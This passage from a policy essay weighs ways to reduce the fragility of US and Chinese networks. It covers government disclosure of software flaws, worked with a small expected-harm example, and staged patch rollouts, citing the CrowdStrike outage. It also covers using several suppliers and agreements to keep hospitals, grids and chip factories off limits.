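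Other researchers are less optimistic about the near future. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than fixing them. Lohn, who found no overall winner, lists systemic vulnerabilities among the attackers' advantages and resilience among the defenders'. Large companies will probably benefit first, but Lindsay worries that many smaller organisations and public agencies lack the money or skills to install fixes in time, and a small supplier can be as important to a network as a large one.

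The argument that intrusion leads to repair is also stronger for researchers than for spies. Researchers normally report a flaw so that the maker can fix it, but a state that wants to keep its access has a reason to say nothing. The software then improves only if someone else finds the flaw or catches the intruder.

### What would reduce the fragility?

#### Reporting flaws

Governments could report more of the flaws they find. Suppose keeping one flaw secret is worth 3 units to a spy agency, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that someone else steals or discovers it and does 40 units of harm, 10 of them in the agency's own country. The expected harm is 4 units worldwide but only 1 at home. A government that counts only its own losses will keep the flaw secret, even though the world would be better off if the government reported it.

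AI could change this calculation by making it easier for others to find the same flaw. If the chance of that rose to 40 percent, the expected harm at home would be 4 units, and the government would do better to report the flaw. Some evidence of this shift came in May 2026, when, according to The Next Web, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find a flaw and exploit it before any defender knew about it.

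A government can report flaws without an agreement, and without trusting its rival to do the same, because the fix protects its own networks. The United States already has a process for several agencies to weigh whether to disclose a flaw. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, which helps it coordinate repairs but could also let its hackers learn of the flaws early. Neither country can check which flaws the other has kept secret.

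More disclosure would also mean more patches to install. Washington Spectator notes that small teams with limited resources maintain much of the software the internet depends on, and a government could overwhelm such a team by reporting hundreds of flaws at once. Money and tested fixes would help the team more than a list of problems.

Suppliers can make patches less dangerous by releasing them in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But each stage takes time, and the machines still waiting for the patch remain exposed. Mullin wants companies to warn customers before large upgrades so that they can prepare, a modest proposal that costs little and requires no cooperation from Beijing.

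#### Using several suppliers

If the ten services in the earlier example split evenly between two independent platforms, the chance that all of them fail in the same year drops from 5 percent to 0.25 percent. The chance that at least one platform fails rises to almost 10 percent, so customers would face more partial outages but fewer complete ones.

The benefit depends on the platforms being independent. If both used a common component with a 1 percent chance of failing, the risk of a total failure would rise fivefold to about 1.25 percent. Companies may not know that they share such a component. For example, competing businesses with different cloud providers can all run websites that depend on PHP.

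A customer can move to a second cloud provider much faster than a country can build an advanced chip factory, so diversity will be hardest to achieve in chip making. In the meantime, stores of spare transformers and other parts would shorten repairs.

The United States and China could also separate their supply chains completely, which would make a failure in one country less likely to affect the other. But if each country still relied on one main supplier, its services would be as fragile as before, and either country could attack the other without worrying about hurting itself. American companies would also lose access to tools like the one Hugging Face used. Several suppliers within each country would avoid more of these problems than two separate national systems would.

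#### Agreeing to leave some targets alone

The two governments could also agree not to break into certain systems, such as hospitals, power grids and the computers that run chip factories. Both would benefit, and unlike the 2015 pledge on trade secrets, such a ban would apply whatever the intruder's purpose. Also in 2015, a UN group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. That voluntary rule did not clearly forbid breaking in and waiting, which the American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing.

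Agreeing on which targets to put off limits would be difficult. A power grid supplies military bases as well as hospitals, and the same data centre may serve an army, a bank and a laboratory training a frontier model. Governments that want to be able to sabotage a rival's AI project would be especially reluctant to protect data centres. Model repositories and widely used software might be easier to agree on, since tampering with them could harm both countries and would do little to stop a particular training run.

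Neither side could be sure the other had removed all its hidden access, so the agreement could start with a few systems that both already watch closely. It would not stop criminals, and it would have made no difference to CrowdStrike's faulty update or the FAA's overloaded network. Staged updates and spare equipment would have helped in cases like those, and either country can pay for them without waiting for the other.
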